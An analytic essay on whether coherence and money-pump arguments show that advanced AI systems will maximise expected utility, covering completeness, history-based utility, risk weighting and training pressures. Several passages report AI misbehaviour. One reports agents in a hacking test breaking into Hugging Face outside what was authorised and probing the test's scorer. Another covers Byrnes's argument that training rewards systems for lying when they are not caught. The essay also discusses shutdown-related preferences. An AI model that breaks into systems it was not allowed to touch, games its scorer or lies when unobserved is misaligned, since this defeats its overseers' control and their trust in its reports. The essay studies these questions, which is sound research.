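The philosopher Philip Pettit suggested a solution in 1991. People prefer options because of properties they take them to have, such as being safe or being brave, so we can count two outcomes as different when they differ in a property the person cares about. Maurice's preferences are then coherent if he does care about not being a coward, but not if he made up that concern afterwards. We don't have to judge whether he *should* care. But we can no longer work out from his choices alone which outcomes to count as different. We need some other way to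 find out what he cares about, which a strict behaviourist about preferences can't provide.

James Dreier accepted that behaviour alone could never show that someone has intransitive preferences. Someone who chooses X over Y on Monday and Y over Z on Tuesday has faced two different Ys, since they came at different times and with different alternatives. Dreier proposes asking her whether she was distinguishing between them, and if she says she wasn't, she is inconsistent by her own account.

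Another reply is that Broome asks decision theory for something it was never meant to supply. According to *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017), the standard theory assumes that the description of a decision problem already includes everything relevant to the agent, so it can't be used to judge whether that description is legitimate. This reply lets the moderate Humean keep demanding coherence once the problem is described, but it doesn't help a forecaster, who doesn't know what will be relevant to a future AI system.

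Broome's solution is better suited to judging agents than to predicting them. Even if it were irrational to care whether a banana arrives at time 1 or time 2, an AI system might care. A forecaster needs to know which differences the system responds to, which is closer to Pettit's solution. It is easy to ask a language model Dreier's question, but the model's answer is weak evidence for the reasons given in the last section.

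Developers can, however, run an experiment on an AI system that nobody can run on Maurice. They can save the system's state, start three identical copies from it, and offer each a different pair of foods. If the copies choose banana over apple, carrot over banana and apple over carrot, neither the date nor their past can explain the cycle, because they share both. Someone defending the model would have to say that the system cares about which option it turned down, which is possible but a poor explanation without independent evidence of such a concern. The triviality objection is therefore strongest when we watch a single run of behaviour, and weaker when we can find out what the system would have done with other offers.

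### Restrictions on the utility function

Bales thinks the model can become informative again if we restrict the utility functions we ascribe to AI systems. The restriction can't be arbitrary, because it has to be true of those systems. This requirement makes the coherence argument less appealing, because the argument had seemed to predict the behaviour of unfamiliar machines from almost no assumptions about them.

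Modellers often assume that utility is state-based, meaning that it depends only on how the world ends up. This is a substantive assumption, because it means the system doesn't care what it did along the way. History-based utility may depend on the whole sequence of actions and events, as the twitching robot's does. If our trader's utility depends only on the food and money it finally holds, and it likes money, then an apple and £1.00 is better than an apple and £0.97, so the three trades are a mistake after all.

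We have to formulate the restriction to final states carefully, because the final state of the world contains records of the past. A utility function could assign value to a receipt that lists the system's trades, and it would then effectively depend on history. The restriction also excludes many ordinary concerns, such as keeping promises or never being the first to betray a partner.

The way outcomes are described can change which plan is best for an AI system, as an example from the discussion of *Foom and doom 2*, Steven Byrnes's essay on aligning superintelligent AI, shows. Suppose a very capable system wants a certain person to end up with power. Its best plan might be to imprison him somewhere safe, gather all the power it can, and hand it over later. This plan wouldn't work for a system that wants him to *keep* power the whole time. To test which kind of utility a system has, developers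 could offer it two routes to the same final state, one of which involves telling a lie. If the system regularly gives something up to avoid the lie when no record of it would remain, its utility doesn't depend only on the final state.

Some versions of the coherence argument have to restrict utility further, to utility over resources such as money, energy or time. The vulnerabilities Omohundro describes waste resources, and a money pump requires a currency that the agent can lose. Yudkowsky's hospital administrator makes a mistake by spending inconsistently because he cares only about lives. A commenter on *Foom and doom 2* defends Yudkowsky by noting that he usually states what his characters care about or makes it obvious. On this reading, his examples aren't trivial, but each assumes a goal that the theorem doesn't provide.

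How developers select an AI system could be evidence that it is concerned with resources. But if a firm keeps only the trading programs that make the most money, we can predict only how those programs will handle similar trades. Likewise, chess programs that developers selected for winning waste very few opportunities on the board and play far better than any human, but they consider only legal moves and never try to distract an opponent.

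Simplicity is another candidate. Bales suggests that AI systems may have relatively simple utility functions, either because these are easier to compute with or because successful agents tend to favour simplicity in general. This would exclude a function that rewards a million unrelated responses, but not the twitching robot's function, which can be stated as "always twitch".

Simplicity is useful for choosing between a simple goal and a simple policy as explanations of the same behaviour. Suppose someone walks to work by the same streets every morning. We can explain her route by a policy of turning left at the bakery or by the goal of getting to work. If the street by the bakery is closed, only the goal leads us to expect that she will find another way. The goal is probably the better guide when she has time to think, but the policy is often better for habits and moral rules. Many people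 follow the short rule "never lie", but a utility function over states of the world that reproduces it would be long and awkward. To test whether simple goals are the right assumption for an AI system, researchers could fit both kinds of description to its behaviour in familiar situations and compare their predictions in unfamiliar ones. They would also have to define "simple", because the simplicity of a description depends on the language it is written in.

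Bales and Richard Ngo argue for a restriction to goals of wide scope, which Bales describes as goals that apply over long times and large areas and are hard to satisfy. The utility function of Omohundro's chess machine has wide scope because it counts every win, wherever and whenever the game takes place, while one that assigns 1 to winning the present game does not. Wide scope would give a system a use for more resources and a longer life, so it matters to the power-seeking theorems discussed later. The restriction assumes that a goal learned in training will extend beyond the tasks on which it was learned. A chess program that deliberately lost today's game to win ten next week would be evidence for this assumption, and one that never sacrificed anything in the present game for a later one would be evidence against it.

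These restrictions are independent. For example, an AI system that wanted no one anywhere to ever lie would have a simple goal of very wide scope, and its utility would be history-based. Choosing the right restriction requires knowing enough about a system's goals, and Bales wonders whether that knowledge will be more useful than the expected-utility model itself. He recommends using the model alongside others, including informal accounts of goal-directed behaviour and game theory.

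### Which agents training produces

Defenders of the coherence argument reply that twitching robots were never the concern. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, grants that every object in the universe perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever it actually causes. But he argues that if it is a *good idea* to model something as an expected-utility maximiser, its behaviour will look goal-directed. The chess program makes this plausible. I can predict that a strong program will beat me without being able to predict any of its moves, but I can't write down the twitching robot's utility function unless I already know everything it will do. Fernandez's point makes the model informative about the systems it is useful for, but leaves open whether advanced AI will be one of them, because the coherence argument establishes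 only that some utility function fits.

Grace replies that whether a creature is coherent depends on the preferences it actually has. If our trader cares about food and money and has no interest in dates, it is three pence worse off by its own standards and would have a reason to change, even though an observer could invent a utility function that makes it look coherent. This reply requires the kind of realism about preferences discussed in the last section. It also shows only that systems which already care about something face pressure to pursue it more consistently.

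The most direct defence appeals to training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. If developers score our trader by the value of the food and money it holds at the end of each session, every trip round the circle costs it three pence. Training will therefore discourage the circle, whatever preference the system had about bananas at time 1. Developers want systems that are useful for a wide range of tasks, so they will train for results, and this will remove arbitrary preferences over histories. A defender in the discussion of *Foom and doom 2* argues that usefulness and generality first narrow down what the system could care about, and that coherence arguments apply only after that.

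This answers the triviality objection, but it relies on a premise about what developers reward, and they can reward other things. Critics of the inference from decision theory to world-optimising AI describe a trading program that does whatever a profit-maximising program would do if that is legal, and otherwise makes no trade. It maximises a utility function over histories, nobody can money-pump it, and it earns as much as the profit-maximising program wherever that program's trades are legal. The critics also think companies have good commercial reasons to prefer it, since a program that ignores the law can do its owner great harm.

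It would be harder to train because profits arrive every day, while courts take years to decide whether a trade was legal. If developers trained the profit-maximiser first and the copy afterwards, they might have to pay for two training runs, and a sufficiently capable profit-maximiser could be dangerous before anyone had copied it. The critics think developers could choose to accept these drawbacks, but expect them to be less willing to do so if companies are racing to build superintelligence.

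Byrnes is more pessimistic. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, he argues that reinforcement learning turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". Suppose a lie earns a system 1 point, honesty earns it nothing, and the people grading it take off 5 points for each lie they detect. If they detect one lie in ten, lying earns 1 − 0.1 · 5 = 0.5 points on average, so training favours it. Training would favour honesty only if they detected more than 20% of lies. The developers meant to reward a history without lies, but the score can depend only on what the graders notice.

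In the discussion of *Foom and doom 2*, the defender of Yudkowsky argues that concern for one's own conduct might also disappear when AI systems build their successors. On this argument, a system that objects to committing murder itself need not build a successor with the same objection, while a system that wants more people to live has good reason to build a successor that wants this too. Byrnes answers that some history-based goals don't refer to the agent's own actions. For example, a system that wants people to remain in control at every moment would want its successor to keep them in control too.

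Byrnes also argues that great ability requires caring about results. An AI system that founds a company and runs it for years can't be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds actions that work. In his view, the only two practical explanations are that the system wants certain things to happen and searches for ways to bring them about, or that it imitates people who do. He thinks today's language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation, which is why they are not ruthless. He also thinks imitation can't take them far beyond what people already know.

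Readers of Byrnes's essay objected that developers now use more and more reinforcement learning, and that a good enough imitator would also copy how people invent things, including their social instincts. He replied with a thought experiment about language models sealed in a box for thousands of years. The models would have to decide which new ideas to keep, and he claims that errors would pile up unless they judged those ideas by their results. He also expects the influence of human examples to fade over the centuries. Even if he is right, a system could judge ideas by their results and still care how it gets those results, as human scientists do. His case for ruthlessness depends on the further claim that nobody knows how to train a system to care about this, and new training methods could make that claim false.

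In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Defenders of the coherence argument cite the attack as an example of training producing agents that pursue results. The agents took a route that nobody had authorised, which counts against their having a firm concern with staying inside the rules. But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, and an interest in the scorer of one test is weak evidence for a goal of wide scope.

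## Whether every pair of options can be ranked

A chess machine that cares only about how many games it wins can rank any two outcomes by counting wins. An agent that cares about several things can rank every pair of outcomes only if it would trade one thing for another at some rate. Assuming that an agent can rank every pair of options (completeness) therefore means assuming that everything it values can be traded off on one scale.

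Some AI systems have such a scale because engineers built it in. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang 2025) describes the planning software of self-driving cars, which scores every possible path by a weighted sum of safety, comfort, progress and energy use, then picks the path with the best score. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios, and nobody claims the weights represent a defensible ethical judgement about risk. People often seem to lack such a formula. Jean-Paul Sartre's student had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother, and he found neither option better, even with good estimates of what he could do for each. The coherence argument has to show that advanced AI systems will not be in the student's position, whether or not anyone gave them a formula.

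### The small-improvement test

An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley illustrates the first, indifference, with two pots that each contain ten dollar bills. An agent that cares about money has no preference between them, but if someone adds a dollar to either pot, the agent will prefer that one.

His other example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and the agent's long-lost wedding album. Again the agent may have no preference, but now adding a dollar to the egg might not change that. If the agent were indifferent between the egg and the album, it would prefer the egg with a dollar to the album, because it prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone. An agent that still has no preference is therefore not indifferent but has a preferential gap, a lack of preference that persists when one option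 gets slightly better or worse. Completeness rules out such gaps.

An agent with a gap in its preferences can still choose by tossing a coin, and the choice shows neither a preference nor indifference. This is a reply to Omohundro's argument that a system has to choose. We can look for a gap by making a second offer. If an agent swaps the egg for the album, and then refuses to swap the album for the egg and a dollar, it seems to have a gap.

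The test assumes transitivity. Someone who cares only about taste may be unable to tell one lump of sugar in her coffee from two, or two from three, and still prefer three lumps to one. If we start with one lump against two and improve the first cup to three, she still has no preference. The test then implies that the original cups can't be ranked, when she just can't taste the difference between them. *Small amendment arguments* (Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens 2025) works out exactly which rationality conditions such tests need in order to reveal incompleteness, and concludes that the tests need not reveal any problem for rational choice.

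### Two scales in place of one

The mathematics of expected utility survives without completeness in a modified form. In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann showed that an agent with gaps can still have a utility function that agrees with every preference it does have, although the function also ranks pairs that the agent leaves unranked. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok removed that defect in 2004 by using a set *U* of utility functions. If preferences over lotteries are transitive and satisfy independence and a suitable form of continuity, there is a set for which

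A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B) for every u in *U*.

The agent prefers A to B when every function in the set ranks A at least as high as B and at least one ranks it higher. It has a gap between them when some functions rank A higher and others rank B higher.

Suppose our agent cares about money and memories, and has two ways of weighing them:

| | Money | Memories | u₁ = 0.7 · money + 0.3 · memories | u₂ = 0.3 · money + 0.7 · memories |
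|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egg | 10 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Egg and some cash | 11 | 0 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| Album | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Family portrait | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The agent prefers the egg with cash to the egg alone, because both functions rank it higher, but it has no preference between either of these and the album. With enough cash, it would prefer the egg and cash to the album. If the egg and cash together are worth *m* in money, both functions rank them above the album when 0.3m > 7, or *m* above about 23.3. Both rank the album higher when 0.7m < 3, or *m* below about 4.3. Between those values the agent has no preference. An agent with complete preferences and equal weights has a single switching point, at *m* = 10.

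The scales in *U* have to combine money and memories. If *U* contained one scale for money alone and another for memories alone, the agent would have no preference between a fortune and a slightly happier memory. Wang makes this complaint about software that lists every option that no other option beats on every objective. The list would include both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake.

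A gap also differs from uncertainty about which measure is right. An agent with a gap has no probabilities over u₁ and u₂ with which to average them. An agent that thinks the two equally likely to be right would average them, which gives the egg and the album 5 each, and would then prefer whichever came with extra cash, however little. If hard choices are hard only because we don't know which option is better, as some philosophers think, the average is the natural guide.

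A coin toss between the egg and the album has an expected utility of 5 on both scales, so the agent prefers the toss to the portrait, even though it prefers neither the egg nor the album to the portrait. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman presents a puzzle about how agents like this should choose under uncertainty, develops a new theory in response, and asks whether the puzzle shows that rational preferences must be complete.

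### The money pump for completeness

If gaps in an agent's preferences led to sure losses, the oddities would hardly matter, because a capable system would have a reason to close them. The simplest money pump for completeness comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In it, the agent starts with the egg and knows both offers in advance.

1. It can keep the egg or swap it for the album. It has no preference, so it may swap.
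2. If it swapped, it can keep the album or exchange it for the egg minus a dollar. Again it has no preference, so it may exchange.

If it makes both trades, it ends up with the egg minus a dollar when it could have kept the egg.

The pizza diner preferred each new slice to the one he held, so his preferences required him to make every trade in the cycle. Our agent's preferences don't require either trade, so it can avoid the loss by refusing one of them. Philosophers call such a money pump non-forcing. It is also a poor way to make money, since the agent may stop after the first trade and leave the trader with an egg instead of an album.

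Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option it strictly disprefers to one it has already turned down, which removes even the possibility of loss. If the agent turned down the egg at the first step, it will not take the egg minus a dollar at the second. It keeps the album, which it likes no less than the egg minus a dollar.

The policy would be flawed if it sometimes made the agent act against its preferences. Suppose the agent has turned down the egg and now faces a choice between X and Y. The policy would make it act against its preferences if it ruled out X for being worse than the egg and left only Y, which is worse than X. But then Y is also worse than the egg, so an agent that looked ahead would have kept the egg. This proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. Thornley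 argues that when an agent loses money because it lacks this knowledge or foresight, its preferences are not necessarily at fault.

In a mirror image of Chang's pump, the second offer is the egg plus a dollar. An agent that refuses the first swap keeps only the egg when it could have had the egg and a dollar, and a policy about options already turned down doesn't prevent this. Thornley therefore also suggests a forward-looking rule. The agent discards any sequence of trades if another available sequence would do at least as well on all the agent's scales and better on one, and it chooses arbitrarily among the rest.

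### What the cited theorems assume

Representation theorems can't replace money pumps as an argument for completeness, because they take completeness as an axiom. *There are no coherence theorems* reviews the other results that AI safety writers cite and finds that none of them establishes completeness either.

Dutch book arguments involve sure losses. Someone who is 60% confident that it will rain and 60% confident that it won't would pay 60 cents for each of two bets, one on rain and one against, that each return a dollar if won. She pays $1.20 and gets back $1 either way. But these arguments restrict only her degrees of belief. She could have coherent probabilities and still leave any number of pairs of options unranked. Cox's theorem, which derives probabilities from axioms about degrees of belief, doesn't concern preferences either.

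The complete class theorem comes closest to what the coherence argument requires. Suppose a courier can drive, cycle or walk, and the roads may be clear or jammed. Driving scores 10 on clear roads and 2 on jammed ones, cycling scores 6 on both, and walking scores 3 on both. Cycling scores higher than walking in either case, so walking is dominated. Driving has the highest expected score if the chance of clear roads is above one half, and cycling does if it is below. No probability makes walking best. The theorem generalises this pattern to policies for choosing actions based on observations. Such a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances.

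The theorem provides the probabilities but takes the scores as given, and those scores already rank every action in every circumstance. If the courier cared about both speed and clean air but had no way to weigh one against the other, we could not write down the scores and the theorem would not apply. As Thornley puts it, the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start.

He finds the same gap in Omohundro's attempt to derive expected utility from an absence of vulnerabilities. Omohundro shows that an agent without vulnerabilities has no cycles in its preferences, then treats those preferences as a ranking of all options. The preferences among the egg, the egg minus a dollar and the album contain no cycle, but they don't form a complete ranking.

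One complaint about this review is that it defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly, as a theorem whose only condition is an absence of dominated strategies. The complete class theorem qualifies under a looser definition. But calling it a coherence theorem doesn't support the exploitability premise, which still requires a reason to expect complete preferences.

Some readers also reply to Thornley that decision theory concerns what agents do, regardless of what goes on inside them. An agent that takes the album and then refuses the egg minus a dollar behaves like one that prefers the album. Perhaps a weaker theorem holds, on which an agent with gaps in its preferences acts as if it picked a utility function at random before a series of trades and then followed it.

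This works for the egg and the album, but not in general. If our agent is offered the egg, the album or the portrait, it may take the portrait, since neither of the others beats it on both scales. But no draw of weights would lead it to do so, because with any fixed weights on money and memories that add up to 1, the portrait scores 4 and either the egg or the album scores at least 5. If a coin toss between the egg and the album were also available, the agent would reject the portrait, so the weaker theorem looks better for agents that can randomise. Even then, the agent may draw a different function for the next series of choices, in which case an observer who fitted a utility function to the first series would make false predictions about the second.

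### Gustafsson's defence of the axiom

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives the most thorough defence of completeness in a 2022 book, which offers money-pump arguments for all four axioms. His arguments for the other three (transitivity, independence and continuity) all assume that preferences are complete. In his 2016 paper *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, he considers someone who can't rank a career as a clarinettist against one in law. He argues that the money pump for transitivity works if her preferences are complete but indeterminate, and fails if they may be incomplete.

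Gustafsson agrees that Chang's pump doesn't force a loss. His own version starts from decision-tree separability, the principle that what it is rational to choose now depends only on the options that remain. At the second step of Chang's pump, the egg is gone and the agent's earlier decision to turn it down no longer matters, so the agent could rationally take the egg minus a dollar. A careful agent should therefore refuse the first swap, because accepting it might leave the agent with something worse than the egg and can't lead to anything it prefers to the egg.

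He then turns this caution against the agent. It holds the egg and receives up to four offers, any of which ends the series if accepted:

1. the egg minus $1
2. the egg minus $2
3. the album
4. the album minus $1

The agent keeps the egg if it declines all four offers, and it decides by reasoning backwards from the last one. At the fourth offer, it has no preference between the egg and the album minus $1, so it might take either. At the third, it would accept the album, because declining might leave it with the album minus $1 and couldn't get it anything it prefers to the album. At the second, it has no preference between the egg minus $2 and the album it would get by declining, so it might take either. Declining the first offer might therefore leave it with the egg minus $2 and couldn't get it anything it prefers to the egg minus $1, so it accepts and pays $1 for an egg it already had.

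Unlike Chang's pump, this one is forcing if the principles behind it are right. But an agent with Thornley's policy avoids it. If the agent has declined the album, it will not take the album minus $1, so it can foresee that declining the third offer would mean keeping the egg. It therefore has no reason to accept either of the first two offers, which would only cost it money. At the third offer, it may take the album or keep the egg without losing anything. As *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* emphasises, the pump works only on agents that ignore what they turned down.

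Gustafsson thinks that an agent influenced by past options needs to explain why they should matter once they are unavailable. His opponents think that carrying out a sensible plan is explanation enough. The section on the lasting self covers this disagreement about choice over time, but a forecaster can partly avoid it. An AI system that keeps a record of past offers and follows the policy loses nothing by its own standards, so the pump gives it no reason to change, even if philosophers decide that the policy is irrational. The pump is more of a threat to a system without such a record, such as a language model that receives each offer in a separate conversation.

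### Gains from filling the gaps

An agent that can't be forced into a loss might still do better with complete preferences. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth once thought otherwise. In *Why Subagents?* he described an agent that keeps pepperoni pizza when it has pepperoni and mushroom when it has mushroom, saw nothing wrong with it, and suggested modelling such agents as committees of subagents. An argument from Nate Soares, another researcher, changed his mind. With David Lorell, he explains why in *Why Not Subagents?*

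Their committee consists of the two of them ordering a pizza:

| | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David receive random offers to change their pizza topping, and either can veto a change. John vetoes switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes switching from anchovy to pepperoni. They may therefore get stuck with mushroom, although both prefer pepperoni.

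Before the offers begin, John and David could sign a contract in which each gives up some of his vetoes. Suppose that out of 100 evenings, the contract changes ten from mushroom to anchovy and ten others from anchovy to pepperoni. Each of the first ten changes gives David 2 units and takes 1 from John, and each of the other ten does the reverse. The number of anchovy evenings stays the same, ten evenings have in effect moved from mushroom to pepperoni, and each man is ten units better off. If one kind of offer is more common than the other, they can have each veto lapse with a probability chosen to make the two kinds of change equally common.

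Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with gaps of this kind in its preferences has an incentive to fill them, by contract or by modifying itself, until it maximises a single utility function. Their argument applies whenever an agent prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and a third. This includes every gap that remains after one option is slightly improved, such as the gap between the egg and the album.

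The committee's behaviour is a little strange, as they acknowledge, because it ignores the future whenever it considers a trade but plans for it when it signs the contract. Thornley replies that an agent that looks ahead doesn't need the contract. If it knows it can trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, it will make both trades, because pepperoni is better than mushroom on both scales.

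Wentworth answers that real agents seldom know which offers are coming. But they can use probabilities. Suppose there is an even chance that an offer of pepperoni will follow the change to anchovy, and the committee plans to accept it. Changing to anchovy is then worth 0.5 · 2 + 0.5 · 3 = 2.5 to David and 0.5 · 3 + 0.5 · 1 = 2 to John, while staying with mushroom is worth 1 to David and 2 to John. David gains and John loses nothing, so the committee makes the change. If the chance were 40%, the change would be worth only 1.8 to John, and the committee would have no preference. Refusing would then not be a mistake by the committee's own standards, at least if it expected no other offers. If it expected many, it would have to compare whole policies for handling them, and a good policy might look much like the contract.

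Training could also fill gaps in the preferences of a system that can't plan. Suppose it chooses between the egg and the album. In 60% of cases, taking the album would lead to an offer of the egg and some cash, and in the other 40%, taking the egg would lead to an offer of the album and some cash. If the system chooses at random, it misses the better result half the time. If it always takes the album, it misses the better result only 40% of the time, so training for results would favour a fixed preference. Thornley grants that this can happen but points out that it depends on the mix of cases. If the two kinds were equally common, the system would miss the better result half the time whichever it chose. A system that learned to look ahead would never miss it, and could keep the gap in its preferences.

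### Whether repeated choice removes the gaps

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves theorems that support Thornley's side of the argument. His agent considers all the plans still open to it and follows any acceptable plan that was not strictly worse than another at an earlier point. He proves that this agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain that it could have foreseen. The result requires only that no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than full transitivity. It holds under uncertainty, both for agents that make a new plan at every step and for agents that predict their own later choices. For the first kind, he assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

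This leaves a worry that Petersen calls trammelling. Each choice restricts later ones, so after enough of them the agent might behave as if its preferences were complete. For example, suppose it swaps the egg for the album, expecting no further offers, and is then offered the egg minus a dollar. It has no preference between the album and this offer, but it must refuse, because it could have kept the egg without losing a dollar.

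He proves that the agent's choices stay as open as before when new offers involve only prizes it already knew about. When new prizes appear, its choices can become less open, but they never lose all their openness. If the prizes fall into groups, with each prize comparable to every other prize in its group and to none outside it, the agent is always free to choose between the groups' best prizes.

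That last condition is demanding. The egg is comparable to an egg with a fortune in cash, which is comparable to the album, so all three would have to belong to one group. But the egg and the album are not comparable to each other, so the bound doesn't apply to gaps that a large enough improvement would close. It suits gaps that no improvement can close, which are closer to what Thornley wants for his proposal that AI systems should have no preference about when people shut them down.

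In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objects that the theorems guarantee the wrong thing. As he understands the rule, the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as though it had complete preferences, so all the trammelling happens at once. People who want an AI system to leave its off switch alone care about what it does, so knowing that it could have picked another plan does little to reassure them. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once it sets off for the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it still has no preference for hay, and tomorrow it may go to the water. He argues that this lack of preference matters for the agent's behaviour, because an agent that is equally willing to follow several plans has no reason to make one of them more likely than another.

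They don't settle whether the gap would show up in the agent's choices once it has a plan. Petersen says he has not yet worked out how his rule combines with the other conditions in Thornley's proposal.

Thornley also concedes that an agent might let its preference gaps be filled, or fill them itself, even if it gained nothing by doing so. An agent that prefers the egg to the album has a reason to resist any change that would reverse its preference, because afterwards it would choose what it now likes less. An agent with a gap between the two has no such reason to resist acquiring a preference for the album, because it doesn't now object to choosing albums. Thornley suggests training systems to preserve their own pattern of preferences, but says he wouldn't want to rely on it.

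## Risk, absolute priorities and adding up value over time

An agent can rank every pair of options without contradiction and still not maximise expected utility. Expected utility adds up separate values for a lottery's outcomes, which works only if the outcomes don't affect one another's value (independence) and no outcome is so good or bad that the tiniest chance of it determines the choice (continuity). Reinforcement learning usually also splits the value of a single course of events into separate rewards for each moment.

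### The Allais choices

In the early 1950s, the French economist Maurice Allais presented a pair of choices in which many people violate independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version in which someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 (1%) | Tickets 2–34 (33%) | Tickets 35–100 (66%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L₂ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
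| L₃ | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L₄ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people choose L₂ over L₁, because they don't want to risk getting nothing when they could have $2,400 for certain. The same people choose L₃ over L₄, because they may well get nothing either way, so a slightly greater risk seems worth taking for a better prize.

No utility function fits both choices. Choosing L₂ over L₁ requires

u(2400) > 0.01 · u(0) + 0.33 · u(2500) + 0.66 · u(2400),

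and subtracting 0.66 · u(2400) from both sides leaves

0.34 · u(2400) > 0.01 · u(0) + 0.33 · u(2500).

Choosing L₃ over L₄ requires

0.01 · u(0) + 0.33 · u(2500) + 0.66 · u(0) > 0.34 · u(2400) + 0.66 · u(0),

and subtracting 0.66 · u(0) leaves the opposite inequality.

Within each pair, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same whichever lottery she picks, so independence requires her to ignore them. Without them, L₁ is the same as L₃ and L₂ is the same as L₄.

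The axiom does allow some caution. If her utility is the square root of her winnings, she takes L₂ and must also take L₄, since 0.34 · √2400 is about 16.7 and 0.33 · √2500 is 16.5. If her utility rises in a straight line with money, she takes L₁ and L₃. An expected-utility maximiser can therefore avoid risks with money only because extra money is worth less and less to it. When outcomes are measured in utility, it must be indifferent between a certain 5 and an even chance of 10 or 0. It can't care about the size of the gap between the best and worst results, or give the worst one extra weight for being the worst.

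### Weighting by risk

In *Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational agent may care about such "global" properties of an action. Her theory starts from another way of writing expected utility, which *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) sets out. Put the possible utilities in order from the worst, u₁, to the best, and let pⱼ be the probability of getting at least uⱼ. Then

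EU = u₁ + p₂(u₂ − u₁) + p₃(u₃ − u₂) + …

The agent is sure of at least u₁, and each further term is a possible improvement multiplied by the chance of getting it. Buchak replaces each of these chances with r(p), where the function r represents how willing the agent is to trade chances of something good against risks of something bad:

REU = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

If r(p) = p², an even chance of 10 or 0 is worth 0 + 0.5² · 10 = 2.5, while its expected utility is 5. The agent values a prize of 10 as an expected-utility maximiser does, but it gives a 50% chance of improving on the worst result a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.5.

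This agent can make the Allais choices. Suppose $0 has a utility of 0, $2,400 has 10 and $2,500 has 11:

| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| L₁ | 10.23 | 9.91 |
| L₂ | 10 | 10 |
| L₃ | 3.63 | 1.20 |
| L₄ | 3.40 | 1.16 |

The risk-weighted agent takes L₂ and L₃, while the expected-utility maximiser takes L₁ and L₃. Buchak's theory permits the Allais choices but doesn't require them. If utility were equal to dollars, a risk-weighted agent with the same r would take L₂ and L₄.

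Dropping independence affects at least one argument about AI. People have to offer Forethought's hypothetical system more than half of the universe's resources to keep it from rebelling. If the system keeps its linear utility and its 50% chance of success but weights probabilities by r(p) = p², rebellion is worth only a quarter of the resources to it, so any larger offer is enough. An expected-utility maximiser with square-root utility has the same threshold, whatever the chance of success. To tell which kind of system we were bargaining with, we would need to see how it chose between other gambles, such as Allais's.

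Buchak's theory has odd consequences of its own. The agent with r(p) = p² is indifferent between a certain 2.5 and an even chance of 10 or 0. If a coin toss decides between these, the agent has a 50% chance of 2.5 and a 25% chance each of 10 and 0, which it values at 0.75² · 2.5 + 0.25² · 7.5, or about 1.9. It would therefore give up some value to avoid tossing a coin between two options it likes equally. According to the encyclopedia, in 2024 Bottomley and Williamson defended a rival theory that permits the Allais choices without this result.

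### Redescribing the outcomes

The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* lists three responses to the Allais choices: reject expected utility theory, call the choices irrational, or redescribe the outcomes so that the choices fit the theory. Buchak takes the first option. Those who call the choices irrational often rely on a series of decisions in which an agent that violates independence does worse than it could have. But whether such an agent must do worse depends on how it treats its earlier plans, which the next section discusses.

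The main way to reconcile these choices with the theory is to redescribe the outcomes. Broome pointed out in 1991 that winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 might be worse than winning nothing after turning down a chance of it, because of the regret. If so, L₁ and L₃ still differ when we ignore tickets 35 to 100, so independence no longer links the two choices.

With the utilities in the table, regret has to lower L₁'s expected utility by more than 0.23 to put it below L₂. The regret arises only on ticket 1, which has a 1% chance of being drawn, so it has to lower the utility of that outcome by more than 23 units, over twice the utility of $2,400. Some people may feel regret that strongly, but this is a claim about them that could be false.

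As with the twitching robot, redescription can make any behaviour fit, so a forecaster who relies on it needs separate evidence that the system cares about the difference. Developers could look for such evidence in an AI system. If the system dislikes L₁ because it would regret a loss, and regret has to be experienced, it should mind L₁ less when it knows that its memory of the alternative will be erased before the draw, whereas Buchak's formula predicts no change.

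### Why continuity excludes absolute constraints

Many people think that some acts are wrong however much good they would do. An AI system with such a constraint might refuse to finish a job if doing so carried any risk of killing someone. Let A be finishing the job with nobody hurt, B leaving it undone, and C killing someone. The system prefers A to B and B to C, and it prefers B to every lottery pA + (1−p)C with p below 1.

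No ordinary utility function can represent an absolute refusal to risk killing. Suppose u(A) = 1, u(B) = 0 and u(C) = −1,000,000, where C involves killing. A lottery between A and C then beats B whenever the probability of C is below 1 in 1,000,001. A larger penalty lowers the acceptable risk but never brings it to zero. Continuity guarantees a break-even risk above zero, so it rules out the absolute constraint.

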